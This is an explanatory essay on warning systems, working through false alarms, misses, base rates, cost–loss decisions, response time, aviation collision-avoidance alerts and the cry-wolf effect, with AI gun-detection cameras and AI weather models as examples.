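# False alarms, missed hazards and the time to act on AI warnings

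## What alarm errors cost and how much time an alarm leaves

An alarm is a signal, usually a sound or a flashing light, that alerts a person to a problem they must act on. The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have the most settled definition. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide for plant operators, describes an alarm as the sign of a problem that needs operator action, generally triggered when a measurement passes a fixed setting on its way to an unsafe value. The industry standard ISA-18.2 adds that the problem is one "requiring a timely response", as quoted on the consultancy exida's page *Alarm Management*. An AI alarm works the same way, except that the measurement is a trained model's score for how likely a hazard is, based on camera footage, sensor readings or text. The system sounds the alarm when the score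 is high enough.

A warning system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or Type I error in statistics, is an alarm given when no hazard is developing. A miss, or Type II error, is a failure to give an alarm when a hazard is developing.

Software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, is now the subject of lawsuits over both a false alarm and a missed gun. It searches the pictures from school security cameras for guns. On October 20, 2025, it flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who had been eating Doritos after football practice. According to the students' account in Matthews (2026), *What is Omnilalert?*, officers arrived with guns drawn, ordered four teenagers to their knees and handcuffed them. Nine months earlier, a student had opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used the software, and killed a sixteen-year-old.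 In Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025), a school spokesperson said the AI did not detect the pistol because the shooter was too far away. Omnilert told WPLN News that nothing had malfunctioned, since the school district had not put the software on cameras covering that area.

The dispute matters in court, but Antioch was a miss by the definition above either way. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats the sensor, the annunciator, the human response and the equipment that carries it out as a single alarm function. No alarm sounds whether the gun is out of the cameras' view or the software overlooks it.

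### One threshold, two error rates

An alarm sounds when the evidence of danger reaches a set threshold. At a given threshold, its false-alarm rate is the share of safe periods in which it sounds, and its miss rate is the share of dangerous periods in which it stays silent. Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, measures a signal's quality by these two rates.

Lowering the threshold lets fainter signs of danger set off the alarm, so the miss rate falls. More harmless periods also set it off, so the false-alarm rate rises. If the evidence stays the same, moving the threshold can't lower both rates.

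Engineers draw this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Hansman, traces the underlying theory to radar, where an operator had to tell an echo from noise. Glahn (2004) credits Ian Mason with bringing the curve into weather forecasting in 1980. The horizontal axis is the false-alarm rate, and the vertical axis is the hit rate, the share of dangerous periods the alarm catches (one minus the miss rate). A threshold so high that the alarm never sounds is in the bottom left corner, and one so low that it always sounds is in the top right. An alarm that sounded at random would lie on the diagonal between them. A useful alarm's curve bends towards the top left corner, where an alarm would catch every dangerous period and never sound without cause.

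Reducing false alarms without missing more hazards takes better evidence, because changing the threshold only moves an alarm along its existing ROC curve. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, studied more than two thousand onsets of ice on South Korean expressways and found that weather data from the surrounding area cut false alarms by 62–67% in forecasts three and six hours ahead. The area under the ROC curve rose by only about 0.03. This common one-number summary is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A small change in it can accompany a large change in how many false alarms the operator has to deal with.

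The right point on the curve depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which can change from minute to minute. In Hansman's example, a false engine-fire warning in an airliner is especially harmful during take-off, so designers suppress alerts then.

### How often a sounding alarm is right

Take a plant that runs for 10,000 shifts. A hazard develops in 1% of them; this is the base rate, how often a hazard develops before anyone takes an alarm into account. The plant has an AI alarm with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%. Most people would call that a good alarm. Over the 10,000 shifts it does this:

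| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard developing | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No hazard | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alarms, 90 are true. The predictive value (the probability that a hazard is real when the alarm sounds) is therefore 90/585, or 15.4%. An operator who assumes each alarm is false will be right more than five times in six.

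Bayes' rule gives the same figure without the table:

predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The probability that a shift is dangerous when the alarm sounds is (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009/0.0585 = 15.4%. The reason is easier to see in odds. Before the alarm, the odds of a hazard are 1 to 99. The alarm is 18 times as likely to sound in a dangerous shift as in a safe one (90% against 5%), so the odds after it are 18 to 99. The alarm is strong evidence of a hazard, but hazards are so rare that the shift is still probably safe.

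The effect gets more severe as hazards get rarer. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) describe an 18-year-old blood donor who tested positive for HIV. The test caught nearly every infection and gave a false positive for only 0.5% of uninfected people. But only about 2 in 10,000 women college students her age were infected, so the probability that she had HIV was around 4%. The paper is mainly about hospital software that warns of patients about to deteriorate. Romero-Brufau and colleagues object to judging this software by the area under the ROC curve, because that number doesn't account for how rare the event is. In one of their examples, the warning score with the larger area catches 85% of deteriorating patients and produces 16 calls a day per 100 patients, of which about one in nine is right. The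 score with the smaller area catches 70%, but it produces only six calls a day, and nearly one in three is right.

An obvious warning sign can be a poor predictor of a hazard. The road surfaces Yi and Seo studied were at or below freezing 27.2% of the time, but ice formed in only 1.5% of those minutes. An alarm that sounded whenever the surface was at or below freezing would be wrong more than 98% of the time.

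An AI system's own score is a predictive value only if someone has checked it against what actually happened. According to the Kenwood students' lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. The Banner reported that Maryland's inspector general for education found that fewer than 1% of the alerts sent to school staff since 2023 had required a call to the police. Matthews points out that some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were false. Still, the finding shows that a confident score can be a poor guide to whether anyone needs to act.

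In the example, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the share of alarms that are false is 84.6%, but some authors confusingly call the second figure the "false alarm rate". Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) did so when they gave a rate of 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003, meaning that about three in four warnings were false. A correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), changed the term to "false alarm ratio" and reported that 10 of 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals had used the terms inconsistently.

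The share of alarms that are false can be much higher than the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-events that set off an alarm. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page on forecast verification, describes a set of tornado forecasts from 1884. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times, and 72 of those alarms were false. But there were 2,752 cases without a tornado, so the false-alarm rate was only 2.6%. Finley was right in 96.6% of all cases. A critic pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right in 98.2%, but that forecaster would have missed all 51 tornadoes, 28 of which Finley caught. Accuracy counts a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad, although a missed tornado is plainly worse.

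### When following the alarm pays

Suppose protective action costs C whether or not the hazard occurs, and prevents a loss of L if it does. If the hazard has probability q, doing nothing costs qL on average, so acting is cheaper when q is greater than C/L, the cost–loss ratio. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces this rule to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Weather forecasters still use it to judge new systems.

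If a shutdown at the plant costs 1 unit and a failure costs 50, the cost–loss ratio is 1/50, or 2%. The alarm's predictive value of 15.4% is well above that, so the operator should shut down when the alarm sounds, even though it is probably false. When the alarm is silent, the probability of a hazard is 10 in 9,415, or about 0.1%, which is well below 2%, so the operator should keep the plant running.

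The totals over 10,000 shifts bear this out. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on six-hour rain forecasts, adds up expense in the standard way, charging C for every action whether or not the event was coming and L for every miss. An operator who always follows the alarm pays for 585 shutdowns and 10 failures:

585 × 1 + 10 × 50 = 1,085

Ignoring the alarm leads to 100 failures and costs 5,000, while shutting down on every shift costs 10,000. Following the alarm costs 3,915 less than ignoring it, even though five in six alarms are false. This calculation assumes that a shutdown always prevents the failure. It also assumes that the operator acts on every alarm (compliance) and takes silence to mean that all is well (reliance), but real operators may do neither.

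If the miss rate stays at 10%, the alarm's advice becomes worthless when the false-alarm rate reaches about 44.5%, or 4,410 false alarms, because following the alarm then costs as much as ignoring it. The alarm sounds 4,500 times to catch 90 hazards, so its predictive value is 2%, which equals the cost–loss ratio.

Lowering the cost of a failure has the same effect much sooner. At the original error rates, the break-even failure cost is 6.5, because the alarm sounds 6.5 times for every real hazard it catches. If a failure costs only 5, following the alarm costs 635 and ignoring it costs 500, so the operator would do better to ignore it even though it is as accurate as before. A lower base rate can have this effect too. With the failure cost back at 50, following the alarm costs more than ignoring it once hazards develop in fewer than about 11 shifts in 10,000.

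If a failure cost more than about 940 shutdowns, even the 0.1% chance of a hazard when the alarm is silent would justify a shutdown, so the cheapest policy would be to shut down on every shift. This alarm is therefore useful only to a plant where a failure costs between 6.5 and about 940 shutdowns.

Forecasters express such limits as relative economic value. A score of 0 matches the better of always acting and never acting, and 1 matches a perfect forecast. The plant's alarm scores 0.80 when a failure costs 50 and −0.34 when it costs 5. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) applies the same scale to space weather, where a negative value also means that users would do better relying on the base rate than on the forecast. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that a single best-guess forecast one day ahead had positive value only for cost–loss ratios between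 about 0.06 and 0.56. An ensemble, which runs many forecasts to produce a probability, had positive value from 0.01 to 0.89. A probability lets users choose a threshold that suits their own costs instead of accepting one set by someone else. Value peaked where the cost–loss ratio equalled the base rate. At that point, always acting and never acting cost the same, so the base rate alone gives no reason to prefer either.

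In this example, a designer saves the plant about twice as much by cutting the false-alarm rate by one percentage point as by cutting the miss rate by one point. One miss costs as much as 50 false alarms, but safe shifts are far more common than hazardous ones. There are 9,900 safe shifts, so an extra point on the false-alarm rate causes 99 more shutdowns and costs 99. An extra point on the miss rate affects one shift, in which the plant loses 50 to the failure but saves the 1 it would have spent on a shutdown, for a net cost of 49. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the total cost only while each point added to the false-alarm rate takes more than about two points off the miss rate.

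### The time an alarm leaves

A true alarm saves the plant only if it comes early enough to act on, which we have ignored so far. Four moments matter in a dangerous shift: when the hazard starts, when the alarm sounds, the last moment when action can still prevent the failure, and when the plant fails. The detection delay runs from the start of the hazard to the alarm. The time available runs from the alarm to the last moment to act, which comes before the failure because actions take time to work.

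Suppose a cooling valve sticks at 2:00, an alarm sounds at 2:10, and a vessel will burst at 2:40 if nobody intervenes. A shutdown takes five minutes to bring the pressure down, so it must start by 2:35. The detection delay is 10 minutes, and the time available after the alarm is 25 minutes. The operator also needs time to check whether the alarm is true. The operator can check and still shut down the plant in time if this checking time is 15 minutes, but not if it is 30.

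Hansman's notes give the same quantity for a car. The alert time is (r − d)/v, where r is the distance to the obstacle, d is the total braking distance, including the ground covered while the driver reacts, and v is the speed. A car 120 metres from an obstacle, travelling at 30 metres a second and needing 90 metres to stop, has an alert time of one second. Aircraft terrain warnings are also timed in seconds, with a caution at about 45 seconds and an order to pull up at about 22.

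Hazards develop more slowly in chemical plants, but often faster than the plants' designers would like. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time from alarm to hazardous event by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the design limit by the rate at which the measurement is changing. On one compressor the alarm was set at 80°C and the limit was 120°C, so a rise of 4°C a minute, for example, would leave ten minutes. In that time an operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. The guideline the paper follows recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for this when the alarm is a safety alarm. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three hazards in a para-xylene unit: an overheating compressor, a column under too much pressure, and a column running out of liquid. All three left far less time than the guideline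 recommends, a problem that even error-free alarms would not have solved. They concluded that an alarm could not count as effective protection against any of the three.

Engineers call this interval "process safety time", but they don't always start it at the same point. The standard that Akintoye and Harrow quote starts it when something in the process fails, but their own formula starts it at the alarm setting, which leaves out the detection delay. A diagram in the refining-industry magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) starts process safety time at the initiating failure and gives a separate name to the shorter interval that begins when the measurement reaches the setting for an automatic shutdown. An operator who took the longer interval for the time available would overestimate it.

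Hansman counts an alert as a missed detection if the accident happens in spite of it, and the plant example supports this. If 10 of the 90 true alarms came too late to prevent a failure, the operator would pay for 10 shutdowns and still suffer 10 failures, raising the cost of following the alarm from 1,085 to 1,585. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* asks plants to set alarm levels that leave operators time to respond before conditions escalate. Setting alarms to sound earlier tends to cause more false alarms. In *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, Paté-Cornell (1986) built a model to find the best threshold given this tradeoff, including the effect of people's memory of earlier false alerts.

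The alarm at Kenwood High School shows that police may respond to a false alarm even after a quick check has cancelled it. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' (2025) timeline, the alert came at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 safety staff had looked at the images and correctly cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, and the first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. The inspector general found that zooming in on the picture on a phone could cause a user to miss the cancellation message.

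There are four competing views of how to treat alarms, and each depends on these quantities. The first is that operators should act on every alarm at once, because a failure costs so much more than a needless stop. The second is that designers should raise the threshold until alarms are rare enough for people to believe them. The third is that operators should check each alarm before acting, since most alarms are false and a check usually costs less than a shutdown. The fourth is that the machine should act on its own, because people are too slow when time is short.

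## The case for acting on every alarm at once

People who want operators to act on every alarm point out that a missed hazard can kill, while a false alarm usually costs only money. For the same reason, they want designers to set alarm thresholds low.

Engineers have long followed a similar principle in making equipment fail-safe, which means that a fault leaves it in a harmless state. On many railways, a weak current in the rails lets a signal show green. A train's wheels short-circuit the current and the signal turns red, but a broken wire or a dead battery also turns it red, and trains then wait with nothing ahead of them. Railways accept these false alarms because a signal that stayed green when it failed could send a train into an occupied stretch of track. An operator who follows the same principle stops whenever there is doubt.

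### A pilot with an alert and a gauge

In *A Model for the Effectiveness of Aircraft Alerting and Warning Systems*, Curry and Neu (1984) analysed a single alert. The pilot in their NASA model can cross-check the alert against other evidence, such as an engine gauge. Signal detection theory, the theory behind the ROC curve, describes how strong that evidence is and how much of it the pilot requires before acting. Curry and Neu then examined what raises the expected loss when hazards are rare.

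They found that the cost rises greatly if the pilot ignores what the alert implies about the probability of a hazard. The same is true at the plant whose alarm has a 15.4% predictive value. Shutting down there is worthwhile once the odds of a hazard exceed 1 to 49. The odds are 1 to 99 before the alarm and 18 to 99 after it. An operator who disregards the alarm will keep the plant running unless a gauge reading at least doubles the odds. One who takes the alarm into account will shut down unless the reading cuts the odds about ninefold. If the gauge is ambiguous, the first operator will keep the plant running despite a 15.4% chance of a hazard.

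Operators can make this mistake by trying to be right as often as possible. The model also covers pilots who minimise errors instead of cost. At the plant, following every alarm leads to 505 errors (495 needless shutdowns and 10 misses), while ignoring every alarm leads to 100. An operator who wanted the fewest errors would therefore ignore them all, at a cost of 5,000 instead of 1,085.

Curry and Neu also found that the expected cost hardly depends on the rate of false alarms. In the plant example, each extra percentage point on the false-alarm rate costs 99, because the operator has no cross-check and pays for a shutdown at every false alarm. If a free, instant check exposed 95% of false alarms and never dismissed a true one, the extra point would cost only about 5. The finding therefore counts against acting on every alarm at once, since a cross-check can only save the cost of a false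 alarm if the pilot looks before acting.

In the model, misses mattered only when the cross-check was ambiguous. A pilot who sees a clear reading on a gauge can respond to an engine fire without any alert. If the plant's operator could catch nine in ten missed hazards this way, an extra point on the miss rate would add a loss of about 5 instead of 49. The case for a low threshold is therefore strongest where people have only the alarm to go on, or have stopped looking at anything else.

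### Half a minute before a collision

Airline pilots work under the strictest rule of this kind. Large airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates the time until each one's closest approach. In the simplest case, this is the distance between the two aircraft divided by their closing speed. Two airliners eight nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots have 30 seconds. If one is overtaking the other and they are closing at only 60 knots, they have eight minutes. Distance alone is therefore a poor measure of urgency, but TCAS also applies a minimum distance so that it doesn't miss a very slow approach.

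The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes two stages of alarm. A traffic advisory usually sounds 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. Pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but they must not manoeuvre, because turning away from traffic that would have passed safely can create a conflict. A resolution advisory, which typically sounds 15 to 35 seconds before that point, gives an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Pilots must start to follow it within five seconds, or within two and a half seconds if it reverses or strengthens an earlier one.

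That leaves no time to find out whether the danger is real. EUROCONTROL counts a resolution advisory above about 10,000 feet as a nuisance unless the aircraft would otherwise have come within both 2 nautical miles horizontally and 750 feet vertically. Only later analysis of the data can reliably show whether they would have. A pilot who looks out of the window may pick out the wrong aircraft, or the right one just before it starts its own avoiding manoeuvre.

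Many advisories turn out to be unnecessary. Most sound when an aircraft is within 2,000 feet of levelling off, because TCAS assumes the current climb or descent will continue and has no information that the autopilot is set to stop it. Pilots can prevent some of these by climbing or descending more slowly over the last 1,000 feet. In more than two-thirds of European cases, the aircraft had not broken the minimum separation when the resolution advisory (RA) sounded. Those advisories were not necessarily false, since a useful warning has to come early. For aircraft approaching parallel runways, EUROCONTROL says the safety benefit "takes precedence over an occasional unnecessary RA".

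FOCA's *Resolution advisories* (2025), a page from the Swiss aviation regulator, states that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. Controllers generally don't know about the advisory until a pilot reports it. The TCAS units on the two aircraft coordinate by radio, so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who goes the wrong way may fly into the other aircraft's escape route.

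### The collision at Überlingen

This happened over southern Germany on the night of July 1, 2002. A Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 60 passengers were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders:

| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev Tu-154 |
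|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | | Controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | Advisory to descend, which the crew follows | Advisory to climb, as the pilot pushes the nose down |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | Advisory to descend faster | |
| 13 | Crew reports the TCAS descent to the controller | |
| 8 | | Advisory to climb faster |

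A copilot on the Tupolev, who had no official role on the flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. But both had descended 1,110 feet by the time they collided, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it. The controller's late instruction might have worked if neither aircraft had carried TCAS. The collision happened because one crew followed the alarm and the other followed the controller. EUROCONTROL warns that a wrong response can create more risk than having no collision-avoidance equipment. This is a strong reason for every pilot to follow the same rule, but it doesn't apply to an alarm with a single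 operator, such as the one at the plant.

The Tupolev's crew did not break a clear rule either. The BFU named their descent as an immediate cause, along with the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time. But it also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted these rules differently. The air navigation company had for years let one controller work alone on quiet nights while the other rested.

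The year before, a Japan Airlines 747 crew had also followed a controller instead of TCAS. According to FlightGlobal, they missed another of the airline's jets by a few metres, with 677 people on the two aircraft. Both cases show the danger of disobeying a true alarm, but they can't show how many needless manoeuvres pilots should accept to avoid it, because a crew that ignores a false alarm lands safely and nobody investigates.

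### How often pilots obey

Even with a clear rule, pilots often don't comply. *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data* (Drozdowski, 2020) presented a EUROCONTROL study of a year of flights. FlightGlobal reports that after eight seconds, pilots were correctly following only 38% of first advisories. They had not followed nearly 24%, and in 33% of cases they had moved in the opposite direction. When instructed to climb or descend, pilots never correctly followed more than 30% of advisories, however long the advisory lasted. EUROCONTROL cautioned that the study was not well suited to determining whether this made flying less safe.

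According to EUROCONTROL's guide, pilots ignore an advisory or move the wrong way mainly because they misread or mishear it, give priority to the controller, or trust their own judgement. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) notes that pilots delay their response or depart from the exact command, which can reduce the benefit of the alerting system. Repeated false alarms may also weaken people's response.

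If the plant's operator acted on only a random 38% of alarms, the total cost would rise from 1,085 to about 3,512. A designer who assumes the operator will act on every alarm may therefore greatly overestimate what an alarm is worth.

### Fewer alarms under the same rule

Pilots must still obey alarms at once under ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, but its designers set out to reduce unnecessary ones. TCAS applies fixed rules to each encounter, while ACAS X uses probabilities to work out how the encounter may develop and which advisory, if any, is best. As a result, ACAS X gives no alarm in some low-risk encounters where TCAS would have given one.

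EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared ACAS Xa, the airliner version, with TCAS in simulated encounters representing about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa gave about 60% fewer resolution advisories. It improved safety by 16–24% when pilots followed the advisories, and by about 47% when one of the two pilots did not. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, estimates in a proposal that the system would make near mid-air collisions about 20% less likely and reduce unnecessary alerts.

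ACAS Xa gave an advisory in 85% of very close encounters, against 97% for TCAS. The encounters without an advisory all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm to safety. Regulators in Europe and the United States now allow airlines to use ACAS Xa, and FlightGlobal describes the European decision as the first major change to these rules since 2015. Aviation therefore supports obeying an urgent alarm immediately, but its engineers have also worked hard to make that alarm sound less often, so it supports only part of the case for acting on every alarm at once.

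### When obedience is expensive

The main objection to acting on every alarm is that false alarms are more disruptive in some settings than in others. A pilot who obeys an unnecessary advisory usually changes height for a short time and then returns to the original clearance, whereas a plant operator who obeys a false alarm stops production.

Lowering the threshold makes the difference plain. Suppose it cuts the plant's miss rate from 10% to 2% but raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. Over 10,000 shifts there would be 2,078 shutdowns and only 2 failures:

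2,078 × 1 + 2 × 50 = 2,178

That is twice the total of 1,085 at the original threshold, even though the lower threshold prevents eight more failures. The lower threshold is better only if one failure is worse than about 187 shutdowns.

Obeying a false alarm can also be dangerous. At Kenwood High School, it brought armed police to a group of teenagers. A pilot who overreacts to an advisory can come into conflict with a third aircraft. For this reason, warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over TCAS, and TCAS gives no resolution advisories within about 1,000 feet of the ground. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac in Washington. A US aviation official told investigators that under the current limits neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa would have given more than a traffic alert, FlightGlobal reports. Designers have accepted some missed hazards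 at low height, where a sudden manoeuvre is itself dangerous.

Defenders of acting at once have two good replies. First, a failure that could kill many people may be far worse than 187 shutdowns, and the lower threshold is then the better choice even with thousands of false alarms. Second, the operator may be able to start with something cheaper than a shutdown. If reducing the pressure for a while prevented the failure just as reliably at a tenth of the cost, the lower threshold would cost about 308 over the 10,000 shifts, against about 559 for the original one. A brief climb or descent is often enough to avoid a collision, but a plant may have no comparable action short of a full shutdown.

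## The case for fewer alarms that people believe

An alarm can prevent a failure only if someone acts on it. If operators start ignoring alarms because too many are false, lowering the alarm threshold may lead to more failures even though the system detects more hazards. On this view, designers should raise the threshold and accept some extra misses so that people believe the remaining alarms.

Suppose the plant's designer raises the threshold, which cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% but raises the miss rate from 10% to 27%. Over 10,000 shifts the alarm sounds 172 times instead of 585, and its predictive value rises from 15% to 42%. An operator who obeyed every alarm would lose by the change, because the total cost would rise from 1,085 to 1,522. But suppose the operator acts on 60% of alarms at the original threshold and 80% at the higher one. The averages are then:

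| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards the alarm misses | 10 | 27 |
| True alarms the operator ignores | 36 | 14.6 |
| Failures | 46 | 41.6 |
| Shutdowns | 351 | 137.6 |
| Total cost | 2,651 | 2,217.6 |

At the higher threshold, the alarm misses 17 more hazards, yet the plant has fewer failures. For the higher threshold to reduce failures, compliance has to rise by about 13%, for example from 60% to 68%. If the operator already acts on more than 89% of alarms, even full compliance at the higher threshold can't make up for the extra misses.

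In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) used experiments to study how warnings lose credibility after a false alarm, which he called the "false alarm effect". He examined how the effect varied with the pace of warnings, the probability of the threat and the time people had to protect themselves. He also tried to restore credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarm. Researchers still disagree about how strong the effect is outside the laboratory.

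### What the boy should have done

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, added this effect to the cost–loss rule. They start by assigning dollar values to the fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, answering the boy costs $60. If a wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The cost–loss ratio is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as nine in ten of his warnings might be false. In the fable, the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms, and Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy may have overestimated how rational they were.

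Roulston and Smith are among the authors who use "false alarm rate" for the share of warnings that are false. Their symbols also differ from those used above for the cost–loss rule: p is now the probability of the hazard, and q is the compliance rate, the probability that people act on a warning. The expected costs are:

without a warning: pL

with a warning: qC + (1 − q)pL

A warning therefore changes the expected cost by q(C − pL), which is a saving whenever p is greater than C/L. If q is the same at every threshold, the best threshold is still the cost–loss ratio. If people ignore half of all warnings at random, the warnings are worth half as much, but the forecaster has no reason to issue fewer.

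The answer changes if people comply more when warnings are rarer and more certain. In the simplest version of the model, the compliance rate q equals the warning threshold, so a forecaster who warns only when the probability is at least 60% gets 60% compliance. Roulston and Smith also assume that the forecasts are reliable and spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

If action costs almost nothing, the forecaster only needs to maximise the share of losses that people prevent. With a threshold of t, warnings cover a share 1 − t² of all losses, and people act on a share t of the warnings, so they prevent a share t(1 − t²) of losses. At a threshold of 2%, warnings cover nearly every loss, but people prevent only 2% of losses because they ignore 98% of the warnings. At 90%, people act on most warnings, but the warnings cover only 19% of losses, so people prevent 17%. The best threshold is 1/√3, or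 about 58%, at which people prevent 38% of losses. At the plant's cost–loss ratio of 2%, the best threshold is almost the same.

Roulston and Smith point out that the UK Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. That looks much too high by the ordinary cost–loss rule, since severe weather can do far more damage than preparing for it costs.

This version of the model assumes that users are very intolerant of false alarms. At a threshold of 2%, about half of all warnings would be true, yet people would act on only one in fifty. Roulston and Smith therefore try a more flexible rule, q = t^λ, where λ (lambda) measures this intolerance. At λ = 0 people obey every warning, and as λ rises they obey fewer.

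Raising the warning threshold helps most when users are mildly intolerant of false alarms. With a cost–loss ratio of 0.01, λ of about 0.2 and evenly spread forecasts, the best threshold is about 30%, which makes expected cost more than 50% lower than a threshold of 1% does. This increase in the threshold raises compliance from 40% to 79%, and the warnings still cover 91% of losses. The largest possible reduction in expected cost falls to about 30% at a cost–loss ratio of 0.1 and is small at 0.5.

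### Why the argument is weakest for rare catastrophes

A rare catastrophe has a low cost–loss ratio, so choosing the best warning threshold can bring a large gain, but forecasters can seldom be confident that a catastrophe is coming. Roulston and Smith represent this with a distribution in which high probabilities are much less common than low ones. When confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, choosing the best threshold cuts the expected cost by less than 5%, because these users respond only to near-certain warnings, which the forecaster can almost never give.

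Suppose forecasts follow this distribution and average about 10%, λ is 3 and the cost–loss ratio is 0.01. The best threshold is a little under 40%, but it reduces the expected cost by less than 1% compared with having no warnings. Raising the threshold does little good when users have almost stopped responding to warnings. The Met Office's threshold of 60% may be an example. Roulston and Smith infer that it would suit users with a λ of perhaps more than 3, for whom the gain is below 5%. Their model can explain why a forecaster might choose such a threshold, but it doesn't show that doing so reduces the expected cost by much.

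A higher threshold is also harder to justify at the plant if failures become more expensive. At a failure cost of 50, compliance had to rise by 13% to justify it. As the failure cost grows, the savings from fewer shutdowns matter less and the required rise approaches 23%. A higher threshold also tends to delay the alarm, which matters most when a failure develops quickly.

The model depends on how compliance responds to the threshold, which Roulston and Smith call poorly understood. They note that people deciding whether to evacuate may copy their neighbours, and that compliance may depend on recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would change over time. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) presents a flood-warning model in which public trust depends on the system's recent successes and failures. In that model, more false alarms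 led to less preparation and more damage, and the best threshold balanced false alarms against misses.

### Giving people the probability

Anyone who issues a yes-or-no warning has to guess users' cost–loss ratios and their tolerance of false alarms. Roulston and Smith argue that forecasters who aren't willing to state and defend those guesses should publish only probabilities and let users decide when to act. They don't conclude that forecasters should simply warn less often.

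In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) tested this proposal on students who played 100 rounds of a cost–loss game. In each round a player could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The probability of a loss averaged 50% but varied from round to round. Some players saw the probability, while others saw only advice, based on the cost–loss rule, about whether to pay.

When paying cost 75 tokens, the best choice without a forecast was to take the risk, so advice to pay worked like an alarm. Players who saw the probability paid in 88% of the rounds in which paying was best, compared with 62% for players who saw only the advice. When paying cost 25 tokens, the best choice without a forecast was to pay, so the forecast was useful mainly for showing when to take the risk. Players who saw the probability took the risk in 94% of the rounds in which that was best, compared with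 68% for players who saw only the advice.

Showing players probabilities weakened the cry-wolf effect but did not remove it. The more often past forecasts had been wrong, the less willing players were to depart from their default. Players who saw probabilities were also slightly less likely to stick with the default when it was best. They did so 81% and 78% of the time, compared with 86% and 87% for players who saw only advice. Showing both the probability and the advice kept most of the benefit of each. Explaining how the advice was calculated was not an effective substitute for showing the probability.

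The stakes in this game were tiny (100 tokens were worth ten cents), and losses were common. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) used a task closer to real warnings, in which participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports that people were more likely to trust and follow warnings that included a probability.

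At the plant, a display reading "15%" would help only an operator who knew that 2% is enough to justify a shutdown. Other operators might think 15% is low enough to keep running. Bolton and Katok's results suggest that the display should both show the probability and recommend a shutdown.

### Alarms with several levels

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, is a compromise between showing a number and sounding a single alarm. It has at least two thresholds: a score above the lower one sets off a warning, often an amber light, and a score above the higher one sets off a full alarm, often a red light. This lets the designer keep the low threshold while giving weak and strong evidence different signals.

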